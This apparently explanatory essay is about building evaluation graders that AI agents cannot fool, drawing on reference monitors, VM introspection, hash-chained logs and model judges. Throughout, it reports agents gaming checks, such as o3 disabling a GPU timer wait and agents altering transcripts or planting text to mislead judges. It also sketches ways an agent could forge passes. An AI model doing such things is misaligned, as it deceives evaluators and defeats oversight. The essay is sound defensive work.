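Fooling several independent checkers at once is far harder than writing a nine-line conftest.py, and evaluators can make it even harder by adding checkers and keeping them up to date. But AI models are getting better at finding bugs in these checkers. GPT-5.6 Sol helped a researcher find another kernel bug in July, although the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) says the bug didn't affect Comparator. People and AI models who read Kumar's proof could tell that it was cheating, but *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* predicts that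 within a year, a false proof will get past both kinds of reviewer.

### Proving the wrong theorem

Even a bug-free kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches what the evaluator meant. Translating a problem into Lean is easy to get wrong. Lean evaluates 2/0 as 0, and it evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 when the variables are declared as natural numbers, so a formula that looks right on paper can mean something else. If the translated assumptions contradict each other, every conclusion follows from them and the proof is trivial.

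Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks and found 398 defects that a computer could confirm, such as false theorems and contradictory assumptions. Half of them were axioms in a single benchmark, and some versions share problems, so the total isn't an error rate. Subtler mismatches between the formal and informal statements are more common. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) reports them in more than half of the problems in miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems.

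These errors can make scores too low or too high. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with confirmed defects, none of which was provable as written. Two AI provers that had solved none of the originals then solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. Other errors make a problem too easy. The AI system Aristotle solved Problem 124 from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list of problems, but the formal version was weaker than he intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

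For open-ended problems, someone has to check the agent's answer as well as its proof. Suppose a challenge asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false. The agent has to fill in a blank with its answer and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to it. *Comparator* warns that an agent could fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself, since any statement is equivalent to itself. The proof would be valid, but it wouldn't show whether the hypothesis is true.

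Proofs about software have the same weakness. If the statement being proved requires only that a function return a sorted list, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The statement also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A proof about one function doesn't cover the rest of the program, or the software that runs it, unless the statement includes them.

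Testing with fresh inputs is useful even for software that comes with a proof. *Who Watches the Watchers* describes a researcher running a fuzzer, a tool that generates large numbers of unusual inputs, on a file-compression program verified in Lean. Fuzzing revealed that the program's archive reader used a file size without checking it, which an attacker could exploit to make the program fail. It also revealed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that executes compiled Lean programs, which a 156-byte ZIP file could trigger.

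## Observers with access the agent lacks

In many tasks, the result is a change to a system, such as a running service, an edited database record, a website post or a new desktop setting. Copying the agent's files to a clean machine can lose that result, which is why SplitBench doesn't grade running services. The grader has to inspect the live system, but the agent may control much of it, so the grader needs a privileged witness, an observer with access the agent lacks.

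### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Guarding the computer from outsiders wasn't enough, because a legitimate user could write a program that attacked it from within. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described a solution called a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three requirements:

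- The monitor must be tamper-proof, or an attacker could simply change the checks.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs can bypass the monitor, they become part of the security mechanism and have to be tamper-proof and verifiable too.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson used these requirements to explain what was wrong with GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but it suspended this check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. The whole operating system couldn't serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

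A privileged witness usually only observes, while a reference monitor also blocks actions, but the same three requirements apply to both. The agent must not be able to alter the witness, no attempt should pass unless the witness has checked it, and the witness should be simple enough to verify. FrontierSWE's harness broke the second requirement by accepting a score the agent had written if the checking program crashed. The third requirement favours witnesses such as a short database query, which is much easier to verify than a program that has to open and interpret any spreadsheet an agent might produce.

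### Looking into a virtual machine from outside

An observer inside the agent's machine can see a lot, but an agent with administrator rights can tamper with that observer. An observer elsewhere on the network is safer but sees only the traffic. *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) describes a way to get most of the advantages of both.

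A virtual machine gets its memory, disk and processor time from a program underneath it, the virtual machine monitor. Garfinkel and Rosenblum used this program to watch the virtual machine from outside, which they called introspection. Software inside the virtual machine can't alter the observer, which can read the machine's entire memory and disk and step in when the machine performs certain operations. Some virtual machine monitors had only about 30,000 lines of code, so they came much closer to meeting Anderson's third requirement than an ordinary operating system did.

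The observer sees raw memory and disk blocks, but finding a file or a running program in them requires knowing how the operating system arranges its data. An intruder who controls the operating system can change that arrangement. In *Secure Observation of Kernel Behavior*, Srivastava, Singh and Giffin warn that an observer can't safely rely on what a watched system reports about its state, and that it can miss short-lived changes that happen between observations.

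In the shop with the lost database, the evaluator could pause the virtual machine, copy its disk and read the orders with a clean copy of the database software. The agent couldn't interfere with that reading, even with administrator access. But it could have written anything to the disk beforehand, and a copied disk doesn't show whether customers can buy anything.

### A test order

The most direct way to find out whether the shop works is to buy something from it. Suppose the evaluator puts the database on a second machine, where the agent can restore and change rows but isn't an administrator. The ordering service stays on the agent's machine. The check could then go like this:

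1. The agent stops working, and the grader picks a random product, quantity and delivery address.
2. A client on a third machine logs in as one of the customers from the backup and places the order through the shop's website.
3. The client passes the order number that the website returns to the grader.
4. The grader looks up that number in the database, using a read-only account that the agent can't use or change.
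5. It checks that the order has the right details and belongs to the right customer, and that the database holds a matching payment.

The evaluation needs both the client and the database query, because a website that displays an order number but saves nothing would pass the first check, and a row the agent had written by hand would pass the second. Passing both shows that an order the agent couldn't have predicted went from the website to the database. An agent that restored only the orders table would fail, because there would be no customer to log in as.

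The database has to run on a second machine because the agent could replace database software on its own machine with a program that gave the grader any answer the agent chose. Making the grader's account read-only keeps the grader from damaging the data, but it doesn't make the data trustworthy.

The agent could still write a substitute service that accepts orders and adds rows to the database but skips work the grader doesn't check, such as updating the stock. If the grader also checks the stock, the substitute has to update it. With enough checks, the easiest substitute to write would be a working ordering service. Some evaluators would accept that, but an evaluator who wants the original service back also has to check which program is running.

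### Success that lasts only as long as the check

The ordering service might work during the test and crash ten minutes later. An agent could also leave behind a program that starts the service only when it detects the grader's client. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars similarly detected emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them.

Incident-Arena's graders catch some temporary repairs by restarting the system. Repeated checks at random times catch others. A service that works half the time would pass ten independent checks only about 0.1% of the time. But a service that runs for half an hour and then stops for good would pass a thousand checks in the first 20 minutes, while a single check after an hour would catch it. The evaluator therefore needs to spread the checks over the whole time the repair is supposed to last, or as much of it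 as is practical.

Random timing helps only if the agent's software can't recognise a check. Checks are easy to recognise if the orders always come from the same network address or customer. The grader can instead send a steady stream of varied orders from many customers and look up a random selection in the database. Even then, the grader won't know what happens after the last check.

### How web and desktop benchmarks observe results

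Web and desktop benchmarks differ a lot in where their graders look for evidence. Depending on what is feasible for a task, graders in *WebArena* (2023) may query the website's database, call its programming interface or run JavaScript that reads a page. If an agent has to post in a forum called "nyc", for instance, the grader finds the latest post, uses its address to check that it is in that forum and then checks the text.

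ServiceNow, a company that makes business software, maintains a revised version of WebArena whose developers audited all 812 tasks. The abstract of *WebArena Verified* says the benchmark checks the state of the website's backend after tasks that change something. ServiceNow's documentation, *Network Event-Based Evaluation*, describes less direct evidence. The grader examines a record of the requests the agent's browser sent, including any submitted form data, and the status codes that came back. This record doesn't depend on the page layout, and evaluators can regrade it later without running the website. However, a success code shows that the server accepted a request, but not what it stored.

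Checking requests can also fail an agent that gets the right result by another route. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) reports that some of the new checks didn't work with its agent, Baya, so its evaluation kept WebArena's original checks for many tasks. Those checks test the agent's answer or the resulting state of the website.

Other benchmarks rely more heavily on databases. WorkArena checks records and fields in ServiceNow's software. AppWorld, in which agents run errands through simulated apps, checks how the apps' databases have changed. This lets it fail an agent that completes the errand but also changes something it shouldn't have.

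Database checks may also be less likely to reject honest work. When Dong and colleagues re-examined attempts graded as failures, they found that none of the 24 from WorkArena had been graded wrongly, compared with 17.5% of those from OSWorld and 21.7% of those from WebArena. With only 24 attempts, WorkArena's true error rate on such attempts could be as high as about 12%. The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't show how easy any of these graders are to fool.

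The original OSWorld grades tasks mostly by reading files and command output from the virtual machine that the agent controls. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) adds 31 websites and services that the benchmark hosts itself, including email, banking and team chat, so graders can check their state too. Its 108 tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours and have an average of 27 checkpoints each. The designers also looked for ways an agent could earn credit through files, programming interfaces, browser storage or project metadata. Some loopholes need no tampering; for example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the places along it, a driving route can pass.

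Some graders rely on the agent's browser. *InfiniteWeb* (2026), which generates websites for training agents, has a model write graders that read the browser's local storage, where web pages keep data on the visitor's computer. In *WebPageBench*, Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) used six mock websites whose pages report events to a server, such as choosing a train fare or adding an item to a basket. The grader compares these events with the ones the task requires, so it can check steps that don't change the final state. In one set-up, the agent declared all 152 tasks finished, but the grader confirmed only 59% of them.

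What an agent would have to control to fake the evidence depends on where the evidence comes from:

| Evidence | What the agent would have to control | Benchmark that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Records in a server's database | The server or the database | WorkArena |
| Requests recorded from the browser | The browser or the recording | WebArena Verified |
| Events reported by web pages | Code running in the page | WebPageBench |
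| The browser's local storage | Code running in the page | InfiniteWeb |
| Files on the agent's desktop | Only the desktop it already uses | OSWorld |

An agent that can only click and type may have no way to run code in a page, but one with access to the browser's developer tools could change local storage or report events that never happened. A grader that relies on this data may therefore be adequate only for the first agent.

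Keeping the grader outside the agent's environment is worthwhile even if some of the grader's evidence is poor. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch several benchmarks while BenchJack kept attacking them. Within three rounds of patches, BenchJack could no longer find a working exploit on WebArena or OSWorld. BenchJack could still cheat easily after one round of patches to SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where the tests run alongside the agent's code.

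### Programs and visual judges

A database can't show whether a chart is readable or a slide looks right, so an evaluator can use a visual judge, an AI model that scores screenshots or documents against a list of criteria. OSWorld 2.0 uses model-based judges for 11.53% of its total score and never for more than half of any task's score.

*Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared visual judges with programmatic checks at Scale AI. A programmatic check is a small program that tests something specific, such as whether the totals in a spreadsheet match. It is inexpensive to run, it always gives the same file the same score, and persuasion can't change the result. But it misses everything its author didn't think to check.

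The researchers used coding models to generate 603 of these checks, all of which gave full marks to the correct reference answers. They then changed the most important number in the finished work for 38 tasks. Every check still passed the altered version. In 25 cases the score didn't change. In the other 13, the check caught the error but lowered the score by only 0.4–10.7%, because the number was one item among many.

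The visual judge scored three identical copies of one piece of work 0, 0.125 and 0.175. It also gave a perfect financial memo only 0.5, because the software that prepared the memo for grading had left out the charts. The judge still marked the items about the charts as correct, while noting that it couldn't verify them. Once a vision model processed the charts, the memo scored 0.98, and the judge also detected that a chart by a leading AI model showed a loss as a gain.

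Shi and colleagues recommend programs for anything a program can decide accurately and a judge for the rest. They also advise evaluators to test each check on deliberately damaged work, and to fail a document outright if its main number is wrong. This advice is sensible, but the evidence that programs can replace judges is incomplete. Their programs agreed with the judge on 99.5% of the items the judge had passed, which doesn't show how well they agreed on the items it had failed.

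Neither method helps if the agent controls what the grader sees. A screenshot of the agent's desktop could show a picture of a flight booking when no booking exists. A grader that needs to see a website should get a screenshot from a separate browser, which loads the page from a server the agent doesn't control.

### Measuring speed

Speed has to be measured separately because a program's output doesn't show how long the program ran. If the clock runs in the same process as the agent's code, the code can interfere with it. In one of METR's 2025 examples, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. A computer's main processor hands work to the graphics processor and continues without waiting, so an accurate timer has to wait for the graphics processor to finish. o3 disabled that wait, so the timer stopped before the work was done.

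Accurate timing can also be misleading if the program skips the work. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had made programs for graphics processors run 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers soon found problems with the results. Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check in some cases.

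Running the clock on another machine is safer. The grader starts the clock, sends new inputs, stops the clock when it has received all the outputs, and then checks them. The code can't slow the outside clock, and it can't start early if it can't predict the inputs. The network adds some delay, but a few milliseconds matter little if the work takes much longer. For example, a function that takes 10 microseconds per input needs 10 seconds to process a million inputs one after another. The evaluator still has to control the hardware and the network connection, because otherwise the code could look fast by sending its work to a faster computer.

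### What hardware can vouch for

An evaluator may need to know which program is running on a machine that someone else controls. Remote attestation answers this with a challenge and response that relies on the machine's hardware:

1. The evaluator sends the machine a random number.
2. A security chip or a protected part of the processor holds a hash, a short fingerprint of the code that the machine loaded.
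3. The hardware signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key.
4. The evaluator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program.

In the shop, attestation could show that the agent's machine had loaded the original ordering service, as long as the fingerprint covered that service and not just the operating system. An AI company could also use attestation to show outsiders that it had run an agreed grader on its own computers.

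Attestation shows which code the machine loaded, but not whether the code checks the right thing. If the approved grader looks for the word "running" in a file that the agent wrote, the agent can fake a pass even though the signature is valid. Someone still has to read and test the code, which is one reason to keep it small. A valid signature also doesn't show that the grader received genuine data or that nobody took it over after it started. Anyone who obtains the signing key can forge signatures, and researchers have extracted such keys from Intel processors more than once.

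### Attacks on the witness

An observer usually has to read data that the agent produced, and the agent can use that data to attack the observer. Garfinkel and Rosenblum treat all information from a watched machine as "tainted" because it may exploit a bug in the observer or mislead it. OSWorld's grader had an especially simple weakness of this kind, since it ran a setting from the agent's virtual machine as Python code.

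In the shop, an agent could put a database command in a customer's name, hoping the grader would copy it into a query and run it. It could also build a web page that attacks the browser used for the test order. If a visual judge looks at the page, the agent could add instructions telling the judge to pass it.

The evaluator can limit the damage by dividing the witness into two programs. One runs in a sandbox, places the order and returns only the order number, in a fixed format. The other looks up that number in the database and decides the verdict, without opening any page from the shop. An agent that takes over the first program can return a false order number, but it still needs a matching order in the database. It could use the program to learn the order's details and then write the row itself. To prevent this, the sandbox should be able to reach only the shop, and the evaluator should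 disable the agent's database account before the test begins. The ordering service would need its own account, with permission to add orders but not to alter the rest of the database.

The evaluator also has to decide what happens if the witness crashes. Garfinkel and Rosenblum point out that many intrusion detectors fail open, meaning the system keeps running unmonitored when the detector stops. A virtual machine monitor can instead pause the machine until the detector restarts. A grader should likewise withhold a pass until the witness completes its checks, because otherwise an agent could pass by crashing the witness.

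## Records kept outside the agent's control

A privileged witness checks a system at particular moments, usually after the agent has finished, so it can detect the result but not how the agent got there. Suppose one agent restores the shop's database from the backup, and another copies it from a parallel run of the same task. In both cases, the shop accepts the test order and the database has the right rows. To tell the two apart, the grader needs a log, a record of events in the order they happened. A log can show what happened, when and how.

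Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will do elsewhere. The agent's route therefore matters, even though some people would count an unforeseen shortcut as success, because the shortcut may not be available elsewhere. The copied database is an example, since a real shop that loses its data has no parallel run to copy from.

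Evaluators can also use logs to detect a grader that is too strict. Kirgis and colleagues searched the logs of 13 agents on τ-bench's airline tasks for tasks that almost no attempt passed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as database errors and reference answers that contradicted the airline's policy. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent passed five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%. This is about what one would expect if agents almost never passed a faulty task all five times, so the faults had roughly halved the scores.

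### Where to keep the record

The log that evaluators use most is the harness's transcript. According to AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, it contains the task instructions, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. Other logs cover things that the transcript misses:

| Where the log comes from | What it can show | What it misses |
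|---|---|---|
| Files on the agent's machine | Commands, file changes and running programs | Anything that an agent with administrator rights removes |
| The harness's transcript | The model's messages and tool calls | What a program does after the agent starts it |
| A network proxy | Which sites the agent connected to, and when | What an encrypted connection carries |
| The relay for model requests | Everything the model received and sent | Whether the tool outputs sent to the model are true |
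| A third party's server | Requests that reached the server, and their effects | Anything the agent did elsewhere |

Transcripts aren't always accurate. About 7% of those that Wijk and colleagues evaluated after the ExploitGym incident contained small alterations by agents.

The harness can also leave gaps in its records without any interference. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the records of SWE-agent, a widely used harness, with a separate log of the traffic between harness and model. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Replies were missing for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and nothing in the records showed that they were missing.

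Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. This may not matter to evaluators who run their own harness, but anyone reading an AI company's reported scores has to trust the company's account of what happened.

### Evidence that passes through a distrusted party

Arms control raised the same problem. To verify a ban on nuclear tests, one country might place seismic sensors on another's territory. The owner worries that the host will alter the readings, while the host worries that the sensors are sending out more than the host agreed to. Gustavus Simmons, who worked on this for nearly two decades at Sandia National Laboratories, describes a solution in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. It joins two or more authentication channels, so that each party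 needs to trust only the part it contributed. Everyone can read all the data, and nobody can forge it undetected unless all the parties collude.

An AI company and an outside evaluator could similarly each sign the record of a test run. As with remote attestation, though, valid signatures wouldn't show that the record was true when it was signed, a problem Simmons set aside by assuming that the sensors worked.

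Financial auditors use a simpler method. They ask a company's bank to confirm its balance to them directly, instead of relying on the company's own statement. The fraud at the Italian food company Parmalat shows why the reply has to come directly. Its auditors had a letter on Bank of America letterhead confirming that a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands held about €3.95 billion. In December 2003, the bank said that the account didn't exist. Someone at Parmalat had forged the letter, and the auditors had reportedly sent their request through the company's own mail.

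A grader should fetch a server's log itself, because a log supplied by the agent is no more reliable than the agent's own report, even if it looks genuine.

### Hash chains and evolving keys

Sometimes a log has to stay on a machine that the agent might take over. Suppose the shop's machine has recorded three events:

1. At 14:02, the agent opens the backup.
2. At 14:10, the agent deletes the payments table.
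3. At 14:15, the ordering service starts.

The agent now wants to hide the second event. A hash chain makes this harder by giving each entry a fingerprint that depends on all the entries before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), m_i)

Here m_i is the text of entry i, h_i is its fingerprint, and H is a hash function. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0. If the agent changes the second entry, h_2 no longer matches it. But anyone can compute H, so the agent can recompute h_2 and h_3, and the altered chain will look valid.

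One remedy is to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere the agent can't reach. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) recommends doing this at regular intervals, for example in a write-once store or a public log. The evaluator should also keep a count of the entries, because a log with its last entries missing looks like a complete, shorter log. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain.

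Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed another remedy in 1998. It adds a secret key that changes after every entry. Leaving out the encryption that keeps intruders from reading the log, it works like this:

1. Before the run, the logging machine and the grader agree on a secret key, A_1.
2. When the machine writes entry i, it adds a tag, z_i = MAC(A_i, h_i). A MAC, or message authentication code, is a keyed hash like the one that produced ExploitGym's flags.
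3. The machine replaces the key with A_(i+1) = H(A_i) and erases the old one.
4. After the run, the grader starts from A_1, works out all the later keys and checks the tags.

An agent that takes over the machine after the third entry finds only A_4. It can't run the hash function backwards to get A_2, so it can't make a valid tag for a changed second entry. The grader needs to check every tag, because Ma and Tsudik show in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* that if it checks only the last one, the agent can change an old entry, recompute the chain and add a new entry with a valid tag.

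The agent could also delete the third entry. Schneier and Kelsey's machine ends each log with a closing entry, which the agent can't forge as the third entry without A_3. Until the machine closes the log, however, the grader can't tell a shortened log from an unfinished one unless it knows how many entries to expect.

The table shows which changes the grader would detect if the agent took over after the third entry:

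| What happens | Hash chain alone | Latest fingerprint and entry count kept elsewhere | Evolving keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent changes entry 2 | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| The agent changes entry 2 and recomputes the chain | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| The agent deletes entry 3 | Missed | Detected | Detected if the log should have a closing entry |
| The agent adds a false fourth entry | Missed | Missed | Missed |
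| The machine never records an event | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The last two rows are the most important for evaluators. These methods protect entries after the machine has written them, so they can't correct a false entry or supply a missing one. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a logging system for agents, excludes completeness from its goals. Dai and colleagues demonstrated the problem by adding a hash chain to a harness called aider and making the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written, and all 28 chains were still valid.

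Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that a machine with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted one doesn't need their scheme, because it can send each entry there at once. In the 1980s, the astronomer Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer because an intruder couldn't erase a printed record. Evaluators usually have a good connection to the agent's machine, so they should send log entries to a trusted machine as they occur. A hash chain is still useful for showing outsiders that the evaluator hasn't edited the log afterward.

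### Comparing two records

The best way to find missing or false entries is to compare the log with one from a different source. Dai and colleagues kept a second log outside the harness and wrote a program to compare it with the harness's record. An event found only in the second log suggested an omission, and one found only in the harness's record suggested a fabrication. The program detected alterations in 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 clean ones.

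Readers did much worse when they had only the harness's record. On a different set of 115 altered records and their originals, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

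A second log doesn't always settle what happened. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log lists three emails but the company's mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao would call the case undecidable until another record shows who sent the email.

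Zhao also points out that disproving a claim about an agent is easier than supporting it. One well-documented violation shows that an agent broke a rule, but to show that it never did, the evaluator needs a record in which any violation would have appeared.

### The shop's database log

In the set-up with the test order, the agent doesn't administer the machine that runs the shop's database. Many database servers can log every command along with its time, the account that sent it and the network address it came from. The evaluator can turn on this logging before the run and have the server send each entry to the grading machine.

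Suppose the grader's client places an order at 15:30:01, and the log shows the ordering service's account adding it one second later. This is evidence that the order went through the service. If the log showed the agent's own account adding the order, that would show that something was wrong.

However, the log records which account was used but not which program used it. The ordering service runs on the agent's machine, so the agent can find the service's password and log in with it. Zhao's example has the same problem, since several people could have used the email account.

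The database log also shows that 10,000 orders arrived, but not where they came from. If the backup is on a storage server that the agent doesn't control, that server's log shows whether the agent downloaded it. An agent that loaded all the orders without downloading the backup must have got them somewhere else, perhaps from a parallel run. An agent could still download the backup and not use it, so a recorded download doesn't prove that the orders came from the backup.

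The grader can also compare the log with the database. If no logged command explains a row, either the log is incomplete or someone changed the data by another route.

### Reviewing transcripts

Comparing logs works well when the evaluator knows what to look for. Finding an unexpected kind of cheating usually means reading transcripts, and there are often too many for people to read. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains how the tool behind its cheating counts works:

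1. An evaluator writes a rubric for the benchmark. It lists known kinds of cheating, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and has an "other" category for anything new.
2. Three AI models each receive the rubric, the transcript, the original score and information about the intended solution.
3. Each model reports any cheating it finds, with a reason, the relevant message numbers and a confidence from 1 to 10. It also marks cases in which cheating led directly to a successful solution.
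4. The tool averages the confidence scores. The published results include findings with an average of at least 5.

*Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how CAISI refined its rubric for AI reviewers. CAISI began with reviewers that reported too many cases, because people could weed out false alarms but couldn't easily find cases the reviewers had missed. When the reviewers disagreed, CAISI clarified the rules. Telling reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable on hacking challenges, where flags can be hidden in many legitimate places. Giving the tested agents clearer rules also reduced false alarms.

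People still have to check how accurately the models label transcripts. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide by researchers at AISI, CAISI, METR and elsewhere, recommends comparing a model's labels with human ones on a sample that includes transcripts the model didn't flag. Without those transcripts, the evaluator can find false alarms but not misses. The guide also recommends repeating the comparison whenever the labeling model changes, because different models can apply the same rubric differently.

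### How model judges go wrong

Dubois and colleagues describe some quite basic mistakes. A model may start doing the task in the transcript instead of grading it, or report something that isn't there. It may also lose track of details in a long transcript, or favour output from models like itself. Requiring it to cite specific messages makes invented findings easier to spot.

A judge also needs to see the right material and get the right instructions. *trajectory-judge* (2026) included tests on runs with a faulty step that didn't change the agent's final reply. A judge that saw only the reply couldn't detect these faults, while one that checked every step distinguished all the faulty runs from the originals, scoring 1.00. The second judge's score fell to 0.69 when it saw the same steps but could report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to.

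Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are right. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether agents take shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, the judges Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 93.6% of runs. But on 25 cases that people had also labelled, each model matched the human label only 19 times (76%). The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, so 76% understates the judges' usual accuracy. The two models agreed on 23 of the 25 cases, but the human label differed from theirs in five of those.

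A misleading suggestion can also change a judge's verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that inspected a database, found the 200 rows an agent was supposed to move, and passed the run. When the researchers added one sentence implying that an earlier check had failed the run, the judge inspected the same 200 rows and failed it. Simple countermeasures didn't reliably prevent this kind of error.

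This finding raises a question about CAISI's tool, which shows its reviewing models the original score. CAISI added the score because the models had trouble telling whether an attempt had succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues withheld the score when they asked judges whether τ-bench had graded attempts correctly. Withholding it seems safer when the judge is checking the grader, but a judge that looks for cheating may need it. Evaluators can test the score's influence by running the judge on the same transcripts with and without it.

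An agent can also plant a sentence to mislead the judge, as Wang and colleagues found with the answers WebArena passes to its judge. A transcript gives an agent far more room to do this than a short answer, and it may contain text that other people wrote, from websites and files. Evaluators can mark where the transcript begins and ends, give the judge no tools, and accept its answer only in a fixed format. These steps limit the damage planted text can do, but none guarantees that the judge will ignore it.

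Kirgis and colleagues argue that model judges are worth using despite these weaknesses, because looking for one kind of behaviour in a transcript is much easier than doing the task. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that evaluators should measure how much a judge misses and correct their scores for it. For example, if a judge catches half of all false passes and finds ten among 100 passes, the best estimate is about 20 false passes.

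### Whether a judge's finding should change the verdict

CAISI's advice on handling cheating depends on how common it is. If it is rare, people can review a judge's findings and discard the affected runs. If it affects many tasks, evaluators can make the judge part of the scoring system so that it fails those attempts automatically.

Suppose a judge flags 90% of false passes and 5% of honest ones. If ten of 1,000 passes are false, it flags nine of them and about 50 honest passes. Failing every flagged attempt would mostly punish honest work, but a person could check all 59 in a reasonable time. If 300 of the 1,000 are false, the judge flags 270 of them and 35 honest passes. Failing all of these automatically would still cause some errors, but the score would be much more accurate than if the evaluator did nothing.

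Kirgis and colleagues note that an evaluator looking for a rare and obvious event, such as an agent deleting a database, should mainly avoid misses, because false alarms are easy to check. An evaluator estimating how a behaviour affects success has to worry about both misses and false alarms.

Automatic verdicts treat every model alike. A person who decides case by case could examine a rival company's passes more closely than their own company's. To avoid this, Zhao recommends agreeing on the decision rule before anyone looks at the records.

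An agent has more reason to deceive a judge if it thinks the judge's opinion counts. The agents in the ExploitGym incident tried to mislead a judge that wasn't running. Human review doesn't fully solve this, because an altered transcript can mislead a person too.

If an outside log shows that the agent downloaded a published solution against the rules, a program can safely fail the attempt, but a judge's suspicion usually needs a human decision. When there are too many suspicions for people to check, the evaluator can act on them automatically, have people review a random sample of flagged and unflagged attempts, and publish the score both with and without the judge's changes.

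## Attacking a criterion before relying on it

Every design above rests on assumptions that may be wrong, such as that the agent can't reach the answers or that a judge will notice a falsified transcript. An evaluator can test many of these assumptions before a run by giving the grader work already known to be correct or incorrect and checking its verdicts.

### Four tests, in order

| What the grader receives | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict exposes | Example in the shop |
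|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A reference solution | Pass | A grader that rejects correct work, or a broken task | The evaluator restores the shop properly |
| 2. The result of doing nothing | Fail | A criterion that was met from the start, or a grader that passes attempts by default | Nobody touches the wiped database |
| 3. Plausible wrong solutions | Fail | A weak test | The orders are back but the customers are missing |
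| 4. Deliberate attacks | Fail | A leak or a way to forge a pass | A fake service looks up orders in the backup file |

The reference solution comes first because a grader that fails every submission would pass the other three tests. The evaluator should also try a correct solution that looks different, such as a shop restored with another tool, in case the grader accepts only the reference.

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran tests like the first three on several benchmarks' official graders. On 66 Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks, 22 reference solutions failed, ten got no verdict and one environment didn't build. They attributed these problems to their own set-up and excluded the affected tasks. An evaluator who had skipped the first test could have mistaken the 22 failing tasks for secure ones. On MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, the AI judge rejected a correct paraphrase of the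 reference answer on 47 of 500 tasks.

An agent that did nothing earned full marks on 23 of 146 tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, because the right outcome of these tasks was an unchanged database and the grader checked nothing else. A grader can also pass an attempt by default when something breaks. Wang and colleagues found that Terminal-Bench's harness counted an empty list of test results as a pass because no test on the list had failed. The evaluator should therefore also submit work that makes the tests crash.

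An agent that does nothing can sometimes leave behind something that looks like an answer. In one scientific task, the agent has to write a program that locates damage on a metal plate from sensor readings. The environment comes with a placeholder program that always returns the centre of the plate. The official grader rejects the placeholder, but a grader written by a coding agent accepted it because that grader checked only that the answer was a point on the plate.

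Plausible wrong solutions exposed more flaws. On another 33 τ²-bench tasks, the grader rejected doing nothing but accepted at least one near-miss, meaning a reference solution with one step missing or one value slightly changed. On average, it rejected only 53% of the near-misses on these tasks. On 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks, a reference solution with a block of changes removed still got full marks. The grader for a data-processing task in Agents' Last Exam compared only five totals, so it accepted work that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

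However, a damaged solution can still be correct. Terminal-Bench's tests accepted 44 of 133 damaged reference solutions, but 34 of those still did everything the task required. Only the other ten exposed weak tests, so someone has to examine each surprising result before concluding that the grader is faulty.

### Checking the test solutions

The test solutions can have gaps too. Zhang and colleagues certify a task's test solutions with five checks, which they call gates:

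1. The official grader accepts the reference solution.
2. It accepts some of the test solutions and rejects others.
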